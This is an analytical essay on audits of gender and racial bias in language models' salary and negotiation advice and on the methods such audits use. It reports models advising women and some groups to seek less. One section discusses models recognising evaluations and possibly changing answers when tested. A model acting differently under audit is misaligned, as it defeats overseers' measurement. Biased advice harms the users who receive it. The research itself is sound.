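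A separate experiment in the same paper tested general knowledge. The researchers told each model that it was a woman, a man, a migrant and so on, then gave it multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects. Only two of the 720 comparisons between personas remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A developer who had checked for bias only with such an exam would have missed the differences in salary advice.

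### The $120,000 example

The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) brought this work to a wider audience with one example. It reported that ChatGPT's o3 model advised a woman to request $280,000 and a man to request $400,000 in response to otherwise identical prompts. Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the researchers, supplied the screenshots.

The paper does not include o3, and its opening figure shows answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku about a senior job in medicine. The screenshots may come from a separate demonstration, in which case the example illustrates the problem but is not one of the study's results. Birchtree's blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* adds that the article pairs the highest answer for a man with the lowest for a woman, and that typical answers are much closer together.

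The blogger also gave o3 the prompt once for each sex, and o3 recommended the higher figure for the woman. Asked to explain its answer, it recommended that a woman open 5% to 10% above the 75th percentile of local pay, to offset the pay gap between male and female doctors. The blogger rightly draws no conclusion about o3 from a single try, since one pair of answers can easily suggest bias in either direction. The explanation suggests one way a model could come to recommend more for women, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its number.

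### Advice after a real conversation

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that Llama 3 recommended higher salaries for women than for men. They used a public collection of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had recorded their sex, age, ethnicity and other characteristics. They placed one of these conversations before each salary question, as if the same person had gone on to ask about pay. The question was identical for everyone and gave the job title, employer, location, education and experience, but did not mention the user's identity.

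In one audit, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 recommended higher starting salaries to women than to men, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 recommended higher ones to non-binary people than to men. Both models, which have since been superseded, recommended lower salaries to most non-white users than to white users, and to older users than to younger ones. The differences were small, with the largest just over $400.

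This design lacks part of what makes an audit convincing, because no two conversations are identical except for the user's gender. A woman's conversation may differ from a man's in subject, length and the opinions expressed, as well as in signals of gender. The researchers adjust for age, ethnicity and the type of conversation, much as economists once adjusted wages for schooling and experience, and critics can object that either adjustment may miss other differences. The researchers also do not separate users who stated their sex from those whose choice of words only hinted at it.

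However, their experiment is closer to how people use these products, since someone who has been chatting to a model for weeks does not usually state their sex before asking about a salary. It therefore tests what a model would tell real men and women after real conversations, whereas the other audits test how changing a label affects the answer. Llama 3's advice slightly favoured women in this experiment. This does not show whether the model would have reacted to an explicit label, or in which direction.

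### Advice on what to negotiate for

Born and colleagues published their audit of advice to candidates in October 2026. The first of its two experiments was exploratory and used 6,000 open-ended queries, modelled on those of mid-career and senior professionals who had tried an AI negotiation coach on executive courses. Each query stated the candidate's gender, age (35 or 45) and occupation (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant). The team deliberately gave few other details, which left the model plenty of room in what to recommend. Men received higher salary recommendations in all six combinations of age and occupation, by $2,408 on average.

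In the second experiment, the team registered its hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. These are the newest models in any of the salary audits described here, but their makers have already released successors to all four. This time only first names and matching pronouns signalled gender, and the team used only names that Americans tend to associate with white people. Each model had to recommend a target salary and a range, then rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate over.

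Much of the $5,820 average gap in targets comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose gap was $15,915. The gaps for the other three models average about $2,500. Born and colleagues warn that the pooled figure depends on how one weights the models, and they put more emphasis on the finding that all four gaps are in the same direction.

The models also recommended wider salary ranges for men, by $2,961 on average and by between $919 and $6,892 depending on the model. Claude had the largest gap, with ranges spanning $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. The team interprets this as the models encouraging men to pursue a more flexible set of outcomes. But the wider ranges may partly result from the higher targets recommended for men. If a model sets its range at, say, 15% either side of the target, a higher target automatically produces a wider range.

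The study's most original findings concern advice on matters other than salary. In the open-ended answers, standard items such as health insurance and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both sexes. But women received 80% of the recommendations to ask for childcare support and 69% of those for parental leave, while men received 89% of the recommendations about working with clients and 61% of those about stock options or other equity. These are shares of mentions, so they do not show how common each piece of advice was. Childcare support, for example, could have been missing from most of the answers given to women.

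The ranking task avoids this problem because the model had to rank all 25 items every time. The odds that a model ranked remote or hybrid work higher for women than for men were 2.32 to 1, and the odds for parental leave were 2.26 to 1. Flexible hours and part-time work also ranked higher for women. Equity, relocation assistance, severance pay and salary increases ranked higher for men. In all, ten items ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men, and only wellness programmes showed no clear difference.

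To test whether this pattern matched traditional gender roles, the team asked 500 American adults to rate how strongly they associated each item with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people linked an item to caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (a perfect match would be 1). The correlation appeared in all four models.

A researcher who records only the recommended salary would miss these differences. Two candidates could receive the same figure while one is told to negotiate for equity and the other for working from home on Fridays. A candidate would also find this much harder to notice than a difference in salary, because she could compare a salary figure with published pay data, while advice to ask about parental leave is sensible for many people. But the ranking task is partly artificial, since a real user does not give the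 model a list of 25 items, and many of the differences were modest, as Born and colleagues acknowledge.

### Employers' estimates from full résumés

A month later, Keita and colleagues published a much larger experiment on the employer's side. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They had five older-generation models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, read the résumés as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior human-resources expert. The full design required almost 1.5 million requests. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate than the female versions. The difference was $899 for GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary recruiter. Differences by race were less consistent.

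These results seem to contradict the ChatGPT audit, which found no clear gap when the prompt was in an employer's voice. But most of the résumés also signalled gender through stereotyped descriptions, and much of the conflict disappears when those résumés are set aside. In the 300 résumés that kept the descriptions constant, the male name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. So when an employer asks, the effect of changing only the gender is uncertain and depends on the model, and even on the job title the researcher gives it.

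### Why the dollar gaps cannot be ranked

The table sets the designs side by side. The last column shows how much more the models recommended for men than for women.

| Study | What the model had to supply | Group signal | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Employer's pay offer, from a résumé | Names, or neutral names with pronouns | Under 3 cents per dollar overall |
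| Geiger and colleagues | Graduate's opening ask at Google | Sentence stating pronouns | $783 to $1,324 |
| Geiger and colleagues | Google's opening offer to the graduate | "She" or "he" | −$551 to $331 |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Opening ask for a specialist in Denver | Sentence stating sex | Often substantial, no overall average |
| Kearney and colleagues | Starting salary for a described job | An earlier real conversation | Llama 3 slightly favoured women |
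| Born and colleagues, first experiment | Open-ended negotiation advice | Stated gender | $2,408 |
| Born and colleagues, second experiment | Target salary, range and priorities | First names and pronouns | $1,594 to $15,915 |
| Keita and colleagues | Recruiter's salary estimate, from a résumé | Name, honorific, pronouns and wording | 0.98% to 2.82% |

In the last column, GPT-4o favoured men by $809 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by $15,915, but this difference is not evidence that salary advice became more biased between 2024 and 2026. The figures come from different companies' models, which were asked different questions about different people. One candidate is a graduate with two years of internships and a named employer, while the other is an established professional described in little detail. A model may rely more on the candidate's name when the prompt gives it less other information.

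Dollar gaps also depend on the level of pay, because the same proportional bias produces a larger gap in a better-paid job. A $5,000 gap is 5% of a $100,000 salary but only 2.5% of a $200,000 one. Reporting gaps as percentages would remove this distortion but not the others. A recruiter's estimate of what someone earns would still not be equivalent to advice on what to ask for, which includes a judgement about how hard to negotiate.

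The type of signal is another obstacle to comparing studies. In the work of Born and colleagues, names produced a larger average gap than an explicit statement of gender. The two experiments also differed in their models, occupations and tasks, any of which could account for the difference, so the result may not mean that models react more strongly to implied gender than to stated gender. Within the second experiment alone, changing the model while keeping the same prompts changed the gap tenfold. A difference of a few thousand dollars between two studies could therefore come entirely from which models each team chose.

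Comparisons within one experiment are much safer than comparisons between experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured men by more than Llama 3.3 70B on the prompts that both received, and GPT-4o recommended more than GPT-3.5 for the same graduate. The direction of a gap is also more consistent across experiments than its size, at least in advice to candidates. In the audits by Geiger and colleagues and by Born and colleagues, every model recommended more on average for men when the candidate asked. The direction was less consistent in employers' offers. Gerszberg and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini did not offer women less. Testing whether newer models are fairer would require giving the same prompts to old and new models, which is possible only while the old ones remain available.

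## How the audit signals a person's group

A researcher can change the words that signal an applicant's sex or race, but not the sex or race itself. She has to assume that the new words change which group the reader thinks the applicant belongs to, and nothing else that matters to the answer. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, note that several fields have their own term for this assumption. Experimenters call it excludability, meaning that a name affects the reply only through perceived race. Others call it information equivalence, meaning that learning an applicant's race leaves the reader's other beliefs about her unchanged. The assumption fails if an employer sees the name Lakisha and infers both that the applicant is black and that she grew up poor. The callback gap then combines his reactions to race and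 to poverty.

### What a name conveys besides race and sex

Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, used records of more than 16 million births in California between 1961 and 2000. They measured how distinctive a name is with an index:

index = 100 × P(name | black) / [P(name | black) + P(name | white)]

P(name | black) is the share of black children who receive the name. On the index, a name that only white children receive scores 0, a name equally common in both groups scores 50, and a name four times as common among black children as among white children scores 80. In the 1960s black and white parents chose fairly similar names. Within seven years in the early 1970s, the typical name of a black girl in a segregated area went from twice as common among black children as among white children (a score of 67) to more than twenty times as common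 (a score over 95).

A distinctively black name is a clue to age, because its owner was probably born after about 1970. It is also a clue to where she grew up, since about half of the black families in mostly white neighbourhoods shifted towards names that white parents used. Among black Americans born in the last two decades of the data, names were also a strong signal of socio-economic status, which they had not been before. Fryer and Levitt found that this link with family background persists after controlling for the kind of information that a résumé contains.

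It is less clear how much a name suggests about region. Researchers often take names from one state's birth records and use them elsewhere. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, used names from Massachusetts birth records on applications to employers in Chicago.

Class also affects how clearly a name signals race. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) compares the names DaQuan and Jabari. In New York birth records, about 92% of boys with either name had black mothers, but only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. In an online survey, the 7,881 respondents were less likely to perceive names as black if highly educated black mothers favoured them (such as Jalen and Nia) than if less educated ones did (such as DaShawn and Tanisha).

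This makes results for individual names hard to interpret. If employers call Jabari back more often than DaQuan, they may discriminate less against middle-class black applicants, or some may not realise that Jabari is black.

Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether class could explain their own result. For each first name, they calculated the share of mothers who had finished high school, using Massachusetts births from 1970 to 1986. Among girls with the white names they had chosen, 91.7% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 83.9% of all white girls. Mothers' education also varied between names within each group. Children named Kenya and Jamal had better-educated mothers than those named Latonya and Leroy, and children named Emily and Geoffrey had better-educated mothers than those named Carrie and Neil. In all four groups of race and sex, the names with better-educated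 mothers received slightly fewer callbacks, though they should have received more if employers were reacting to class.

The researchers assigned addresses to the résumés at random, which allowed another check. Applicants from better-educated neighbourhoods got more callbacks, so employers cared about social background or something related to it. But a good address did not help black applicants more than white ones, as it should have if black names mainly suggested a poor background.

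These checks make class an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, but they have limited statistical power because each group had only nine names and each male name appeared on only about 70 résumés. Birth records also show who chose a name, whereas an employer acts on who he thinks chose it. Crabtree and colleagues therefore ran five surveys in which 11,530 respondents gave their impressions of 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. Respondents expected people with black names to have less education and lower incomes than people with white names, and people with Hispanic names to rank lower still on both.

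In the fifth survey, respondents also learned what degree the person had. They still placed people with black names in a lower class than people with white names, though the difference was much smaller when the degree came from a private Ivy League university. So names convey class, and stating a person's education only partly corrects for this. The surveys do not show how much of the difference in callbacks comes from these impressions of class.

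An audit of sex can avoid much of this difficulty by using names that suggest the same race, as Born and colleagues did. The men's and women's names still need to suggest similar classes and ages. If the list included Geoffrey but no woman's name that sounded equally privileged, the audit would partly measure the effect of class.

### Choosing and checking names

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they infer from a name before using it. Gaddis reviewed 89 correspondence studies that used names to signal race and found that only 17.5% had tested how people perceived the names. More than twice as many had simply reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or another published list.

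Testing names for perceived race can make the class problem worse, however. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) tested language models with 40 first names from Gaddis's survey, choosing those that respondents had most consistently linked to the intended race. These names signal race clearly, but the black names that people recognise most easily tend to be those that less educated mothers choose, so the selection may also have widened the difference in class. Researchers should therefore also ask survey respondents about class and age, and match the names on both.

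In an audit of a language model, the group the model infers for an applicant matters more than the group the public would infer. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked eight models to state the race and sex of fictitious applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. Most exceptions came from weaker models that refused to answer or wrote nonsense. The same check could cover class, for instance by asking the model to guess what the applicant's parents earned. However, a model's answer to a direct question may not reveal what influenced its salary figure.

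A researcher can also use many names per group, so that the quirks of any one name matter less. Suppose a model's average recommendation varies among names of each sex with a standard deviation of $2,000. With two names per sex, this variation alone gives the estimated gap between the sexes a standard error of $2,000. With 20 names per sex, the standard error falls to about $630. Asking about each name more times would not reduce this error, because it comes from which names the researcher happened to pick. The analysis should therefore treat the name as the unit and show results for each one. Born and colleagues used several names per sex and analysed them individually, but acknowledge that this cannot rule out differences in perceived race, age or class.

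Surnames also need to be chosen carefully. Salinas and colleagues gave every black first name the surname Washington and every white one the surname Becker, leaving out Denzel because Denzel Washington is a famous actor. The racial gap they measured therefore includes any effect of the two surnames, and using more first names would not remove it. Their comparisons between men and women of the same race avoid this problem because both sexes share a surname.

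### Names, pronouns and plain statements

Researchers who audit models have more ways to signal a group than those who write to employers, since a prompt can state the applicant's sex. But Salinas and colleagues found that when a prompt stated someone's race, GPT-4 often refused to answer or gave an answer that took little account of the rest of the prompt. This was partly why they used names. They also reasoned that companies may hide race and sex from a model but still give it a customer's name to make its responses more personal.

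Pronouns in sentences such as "She has a bachelor's degree" convey almost nothing about class or age, and anyone writing about another person uses them naturally. Pronouns don't suit a candidate asking about her own salary. Geiger and colleagues point out that "they" is also ambiguous, because a hiring manager who writes it may mean that the candidate is non-binary or may just be avoiding "he" and "she".

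A candidate can instead state her pronouns in a separate sentence, or write "I am a female", as in the prompts of Sorokovikova and colleagues. Both are clear and lack the class associations of a name. But people who state their pronouns may differ from those who do not in age, politics or place of work, and a model may have learned those differences. "I am a female" is odd in a question about pay, and could suggest that the candidate considers her sex relevant to the answer or is testing the model.

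Each signal has its own side effects, so agreement between different signals is stronger evidence than a larger sample with one of them. Born and colleagues found higher salary recommendations for men both when candidates stated their gender and when only names and pronouns implied it. Names also suggest class, and stating one's gender is odd, but neither side effect can explain both results. Their agreement therefore makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of the signal.

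### When stating pronouns is itself a treatment

Geiger and colleagues included a control version of the candidate's prompt with no sentence about pronouns. It shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. The table lists how far each pronoun sentence raised the average recommended salary above the control.

| Version of ChatGPT | "He/his" | "She/her" | "They/them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | $3,203 | $2,356 | $2,079 |
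| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | $3,118 | $2,335 | $3,936 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | $1,650 | $326 | $2,811 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | $1,452 | $644 | $1,339 |

Salary recommendations were higher in every comparison when the candidate stated pronouns, whichever pronouns they were, though the two smallest increases for "she/her" did not pass the team's strict threshold for significance. The largest gap in the pronoun experiment was $3,936, or about 4% of the salary, between prompts with a "they/them" sentence and prompts with no pronoun sentence.

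With the January 2024 version, stating the candidate's pronouns raises the model's salary advice by $2,335 for "she/her", $3,118 for "he/his" and $3,936 for "they/them", compared with a prompt that has no sentence about pronouns. A researcher who made only one of these comparisons would conclude that the model favours whichever group the pronouns signal. Comparing the pronouns with each other gives much smaller gaps of $783 in favour of men over women and $818 in favour of non-binary people over men. These are the comparisons to trust, because both prompts contain a sentence about pronouns and differ only in which pronouns it states. About four fifths of the $3,936 increase also appears when the candidate states "he/his", so most of it can't be a bonus for being non-binary.

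The results for the employer's prompts suggest the same thing. In those prompts, the control replaced "She" with "The candidate" and kept the rest of the sentence, so no version had an extra sentence. No pronoun moved the average by more than $1,292 from the control, and some lowered it. But the candidate's and employer's prompts also differ in who is asking, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the extra sentence.

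It is unclear why the sentence raised the figure. The models may associate stating one's pronouns with well-paid technology firms, or may respond to any additional personal detail. A researcher could test this by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "I prefer email to phone calls". If that raised the figure just as much, the effect would have little to do with pronouns.

The control cannot show whether a model favours men or penalises women. GPT-4 Turbo recommended $326 more for "she/her" than for no pronoun sentence, and $1,650 more for "he/his", which could mean that it treats women as standard and gives men a bonus. But if any sentence about pronouns adds $1,000, then being a man adds $650 and being a woman subtracts $674. The gap between them is $1,324 under either interpretation. The prompt without pronouns is also not a neutral baseline, since the model may assume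 a sex when none is stated.

Even the comparison between "he/his" and "she/her" covers only candidates who state their pronouns. If stating pronouns affects a model's salary advice differently for men than for women, the gap between men and women who don't state them could be larger, smaller or reversed.

### How a model learns a user's sex in ordinary use

Someone who asks what salary to request rarely has reason to mention her sex, but the model may be able to infer it from her name, if the chat product supplies it, or from a pregnancy she mentioned months ago. Since April 2025, OpenAI has let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, so such details no longer have to appear in the question.

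Writing style can also reveal a person's sex. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and mentions of being a husband, wife, mother or father from real job applications. Models could still accurately infer the applicants' race and sex from the remaining text. The applications included résumés and interview transcripts, which contain far more clues than a two-line question about pay. A long chat history is more comparable to these applications. When Kearney and colleagues placed real conversations before their salary questions, the models' recommendations differed slightly between groups.

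An audit that varies only names and pronouns can miss other ways a system treats groups differently. Gaebler and colleagues describe a system that deletes names and pronouns before it assesses an applicant. It would pass any such audit, but it could still treat women differently because of how they write or what they have done.

An audit could better reflect ordinary use by placing the signal in the model's memory rather than in the question. The researcher could take one long conversation, change only a few details that reveal the user's sex, and then ask about pay. The researcher would need to choose these details as carefully as names. Changing "my wife" to "my husband" changes the user's apparent sex from male to female only if the model assumes the user is straight, and either phrase also reveals that the user is married.

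### Whether models recognise the test

One of the great strengths of a correspondence study is that employers do not know they are in an experiment. A model might detect the test, because many audit prompts mention a person's sex for no apparent reason and then require a single number without any explanation.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of tests and real interactions and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The study covered many kinds of task rather than focusing on salary advice, and newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

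A model that recognises an audit as a test of bias might change its answers in ways that alter the measured gap. It might give both candidates the same figure, so that the audit finds no gap where real users face one, or it might overcorrect and recommend more for the woman. Recognition could also differ within a pair, if "I am a female" looks more like a test than "I am a male". If recognition only made the model more cautious, so that it took $3,000 off every recommendation, the gap would not change, because both figures would fall by the same amount. Researchers have found gaps with openly worded prompts, so recognition, if it occurred, did not remove them, but the gaps in ordinary use could still be larger or smaller.

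Realistic detail can change an audit's result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied models that screen job applicants. In simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate removed differences between groups. When they added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a limit on how many candidates could advance, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates. The models may have recognised the simple prompts as tests, or the added details may have affected their judgement in other ways. Either way, a researcher who wants to know what advice users receive should check that the gap remains in prompts that resemble real questions, and could ask the model in a separate session whether each prompt looks like a test.

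### Whether sex or race has an effect to measure

Audits should signal race or sex without also signalling class or age, but some scholars doubt that this is possible even in principle. It is easy to imagine the same patient with and without a drug, but much harder to imagine the same applicant with another race or sex. Someone born into another group would have had a different upbringing, schooling and career, so there would be no matching résumé to compare.

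An experiment cannot change a person's race, so Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study the effect of the decision-maker's perception of it. An employer forms a belief about an applicant's race at a particular moment, such as when reading the name. Everything that happened earlier, including the applicant's education and work, is already fixed, so an experiment can change the belief without changing that history.

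Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, break race into components such as skin colour, dialect, name, neighbourhood and social status. A researcher cannot reassign a person's race as a whole but can vary one component and measure its effect. On this view, Bertrand and Mullainathan measured the effect of one component, the name, and a study of accents or addresses would measure the effect of another.

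Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea of an isolated effect of race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that race is a social category made up of the very meanings and relations that an experimenter tries to hold constant. If one takes away everything associated with being black in America, little remains that anyone would call race. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), she and Lily Hu similarly argue that some features computer scientists treat as effects of sex are part of what it means to belong to that sex in a given society. If so, nobody can change the sex while holding those features constant.

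An audit can show that a name matters without isolating the effect of race. If employers call Emily back and ignore Lakisha when their applications are otherwise the same, the name made a difference, however race is defined. But part of the objection remains, because calling the difference racial discrimination requires a judgement about what the names stand for, and so does deciding which facts to keep equal. On Kohler-Hausmann's view, the class associations of the name Lakisha may be part of what race means in America, while on Greiner and Rubin's they may distort the measurement.

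The better choice depends on what researchers want to estimate, and Crabtree and colleagues give similar advice. Researchers should leave the associations in if they want to know what applicants called Lakisha experience. To learn how employers treat a black applicant whom they believe to be middle-class, researchers need names like Jabari and evidence that employers recognise those names as black.

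With a language model, researchers can avoid all of these objections by estimating the average change in the answer when they replace one specified piece of text with another and keep the rest of the prompt the same. The model receives no information about the user beyond the prompt and any stored context, so researchers can control the change exactly and repeat it. This estimand requires no theory of sex or race and no claim about what the model perceives. For example, replacing "she/her" with "he/his" in this template raised the average recommendation from the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 by $783. That would be true even if sex had no separable effect on anything.

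Calling the $783 a gender gap also requires evidence that the two sentences fairly represent how men and women present themselves to a model, and a decision that everything else the sentences convey either belongs to gender or is too small to matter. Salinas and colleagues state that their audit identifies the effect of names rather than of race, so they class any disparity as a possible disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a group without singling it out and without good justification. That classification may be too cautious if a model lowers a salary because it has inferred from a name that the candidate is a woman, but changing the name alone cannot show that the model made this inference.

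## What the adviser assumes about facts the prompt leaves out

A candidate who asks for salary advice may mention her degree and internships but not her current salary, the hours she is willing to work or how long she plans to stay in the job. An adviser who suggests a salary must make assumptions about these missing facts, and those assumptions may depend on her sex.

### How a guess becomes part of the gap

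Neumark shows this with a simple model of a wage offer. X₁ stands for the qualifications that the application states, and β for what each unit of them is worth to the employer. X₂ is the value of everything the application leaves out, and F is whatever makes a worker more valuable at this firm than at others. The employer can't see X₂, so he uses the average he expects for the applicant's group, written E(X₂). If he dislikes employing women, he also takes off a penalty, γ. (Neumark adds a negative γ, which comes to the same thing.)

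offer to the man = βX₁ + E(X₂ | man) + F

offer to the woman = βX₁ + E(X₂ | woman) + F − γ

The researcher has made X₁ equal on the two applications, and F is equal because both go to the same firm. These terms cancel when one subtracts the second offer from the first:

group gap = γ + [E(X₂ | man) − E(X₂ | woman)]

The employer in the earlier example offers a man $60,000 and a matched woman $55,000. He might value the stated qualifications at $50,000 and F at $4,000 for both. He then adds $6,000 for the unstated facts he expects of a man but only $3,000 for those he expects of a woman, and subtracts $2,000 from the woman's offer out of distaste. The $5,000 gap is the $2,000 for distaste plus the $3,000 difference in what he expects the unstated facts to add.

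An employer would make the same two offers if he expected men and women to be worth the same but penalised women by $5,000, or if he applied no penalty but expected women to be worth $5,000 less. He could even expect women to be worth $2,000 more and still make these offers, if his penalty were $7,000.

The employer's expectations also depend on what the application does state. In Neumark's example, a researcher gives an older applicant the same short work history as a younger one. Employers are likely to wonder what the older applicant did with the remaining years, so matching the résumés on experience creates a difference in what employers expect.

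A fictitious applicant has no characteristics beyond those stated, so any difference in X₂ is the employer's own assumption. Neumark cites guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces US law against job discrimination, that employers may not make such assumptions based on race or sex. The $2,000 and $3,000 deductions therefore both count as discrimination under that guidance, and the study can measure them together without separating them.

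That rule applies to employers, and a chatbot advising a candidate is not an employer. Salinas and colleagues say it is unclear whether the biases they found in models' advice are illegal. But the total gap is still informative about a model, for much the same reason. It measures how much the answer changes with the user's apparent sex, whether the change comes from a penalty or from a guess about facts the prompt leaves out.

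### What a model fills in

Even when two prompts differ only in the group signal, a model may make different assumptions about the facts they both leave out. For example, the salary prompt that Sorokovikova and colleagues used doesn't give the candidate's years of experience, hours, current pay or type of employer, and a model may fill these in differently after "I am a female" than after "I am a male".

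In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, revised November 2025), Gui and Toubia found this kind of filling-in when they used a model to simulate shoppers. They had GPT-4o mini play a customer looking at one of 40 supermarket products, and varied the price across 11 levels from zero to twice the usual amount. One prompt gave the current price and left a blank for what the customer had paid last time. As the current price rose, the model filled in a higher past price. It also filled in higher prices for competing brands and later expiry dates.

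These guesses are sensible, since in the real world an expensive carton of milk suggests an expensive shop. But a researcher who wanted to change only the price has unintentionally changed the shop as well. As a result, the model's simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, whereas among about 1,000 Americans who answered similar questions, fewer bought as the price rose. Human participants' histories exist before the experiment begins, so random assignment can balance them across the conditions. The model makes up a simulated shopper's history from the prompt, so that history can vary with the price.

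Researchers could easily adapt the fill-in-the-blank test to salary advice. They would give the model the usual template with a blank for the candidate's current pay or years of experience, then compare what it fills in for "he" and for "she". A difference would show that the model links the pronoun to the missing fact, but it would not show that this link produced the model's salary figure.

Gui and Toubia treat such links as errors because they want to predict what real people would do if only the price changed. An auditor of salary advice studies the model's own behaviour. If a model recommends less to a woman because it assumes she has less experience, she still receives the lower figure, so the assumption contributes to the group gap. The assumption becomes an error only if the auditor claims to have measured γ alone.

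They tried two remedies, and neither transfers easily to an audit. One was to state more facts about the shopper. With 14 demographic facts about real consumers, the average error in the predicted chance of a purchase was 0.225. Adding a score for how freely the person spends reduced the error to 0.097, but adding further traits, such as financial literacy and attitudes to the environment, raised it again to about 0.2. In another test, they told simulated shoppers that a rival to Coca-Cola cost $8.26. The shoppers then bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than that, although real customers often don't notice what a rival costs. Stating a fact in a prompt can therefore give it more influence than it would have in real life.

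The other remedy was to tell the model that the price had been drawn at random, and from what range. This reduced the error for every GPT model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. An auditor could similarly tell a model that a coin toss had decided the candidate's sex, but no real user would write that, and the model might well detect the test for bias.

### Forty-two prompts at three levels of detail

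If a model uses group averages to guess facts the prompt leaves out, stating those facts should narrow the difference in its salary advice between groups. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, describes an algorithm that has data on workers' education but not on their skill. If members of group A have fewer credentials on average than members of group B, the algorithm may rate a worker from group A as less skilled than a worker from group B with the same education.

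Suppose a model associates women in a job with eight years of experience and men with ten, and adds $1,500 to its recommended salary for each year. If the prompt doesn't mention experience, this association adds $3,000 to the gap between its recommendations for men and women. If the prompt calls the candidate "experienced", and the model gives that word as much weight as the group average, the association adds $1,500. If the prompt says the candidate has nine years of experience, the association adds nothing.

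Salinas and colleagues tested whether detail has this effect. They wrote prompts about 14 situations in five areas:

- what to offer a named seller for a bicycle, a car or a house
- who will win a chess match
- a candidate's chances of becoming a city council member, mayor or senator
- where a new basketball, American football, hockey or lacrosse player will rank
- what opening salary to offer a security guard, software developer or lawyer

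Each prompt came in three versions. One gave little more than the person's name, another added a description, and the last also added a number the model could base its answer on, such as a car's guide price. The team ran the resulting 42 templates with 40 names, 100 times per name, and collected 168,000 answers from GPT-4. It also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and PaLM 2, and found broadly similar biases. Newer models have since replaced all six.

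Across most situations, white men's names brought the best outcomes and black women's names the worst. Basketball was an exception, with higher rankings for black players. When asked what to offer for a bicycle, without further details, GPT-4 suggested an average of $226 if the seller had a white man's name, $86 for a black man's, $81 for a white woman's and $61 for a black woman's. When the prompt gave the make, model and year, the four averages were between $332 and $351. When it also gave a guide value of $500, they were between $393 and $396.

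The bicycle results fit the prediction, but adding a description did not always narrow the gap. With no details about a house, GPT-4 suggested offering white and black sellers nearly the same amount. When the prompt gave the house's size, age and location, GPT-4 suggested offering white sellers about $27,000 more. The same details changed the gap between the sexes from $44,000 in favour of men to $11,000 in favour of women. Some answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. The description made the neighbourhood relevant but did not identify it, and GPT-4 based its assumption on the seller's race.

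GPT-4 showed the same problem when estimating a chess player's chance of winning. Without details, it gave everyone a 50% chance. When the prompt described the player's skill in identical terms, GPT-4 gave men an 85% chance and women 79%. When the prompt added both players' ratings, GPT-4 gave everyone a 76% chance.

The table gives the gaps in the average salaries that GPT-4 told employers to offer.

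| Job | Comparison | Name only | Plus age and experience | Plus previous salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | Men minus women | $256 | $251 | −$198 |
| Security guard | White minus black | $315 | −$424 | −$76 |
| Software developer | Men minus women | $1,035 | $895 | −$76 |
| Software developer | White minus black | −$1,340 | −$30 | −$20 |
| Lawyer | Men minus women | $3,638 | $5,235 | −$605 |
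| Lawyer | White minus black | −$527 | $2,110 | −$340 |

For lawyers, stating that the candidate was 35 with three years of experience widened the gap between men and women from 4.5% to 7.7% of the average offer. One possible reason is that a 35-year-old lawyer with so little experience must have spent several years on something else. A model might associate those years with an earlier career for a man and child-rearing for a woman, much as employers wonder about an older applicant's missing years. The data cannot confirm this explanation, and with GPT-4o the same two facts narrowed the lawyers' gap from $2,111 to $1,310.

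### When a fact supplies the answer

Stating the previous salary nearly closed the gaps, but this does not show that guesses about previous pay had caused them. The software developer in the prompt had earned $105,000, and GPT-4's average offer was within about $100 of $110,000 for all four groups. When the sports prompts said that similar players ranked between 40th and 50th, the model put every athlete 45th. Numbers like these largely fix the answer, so the group signal can have almost no effect. The gaps would therefore shrink whether the model had been guessing lower previous pay for some groups or penalising them directly.

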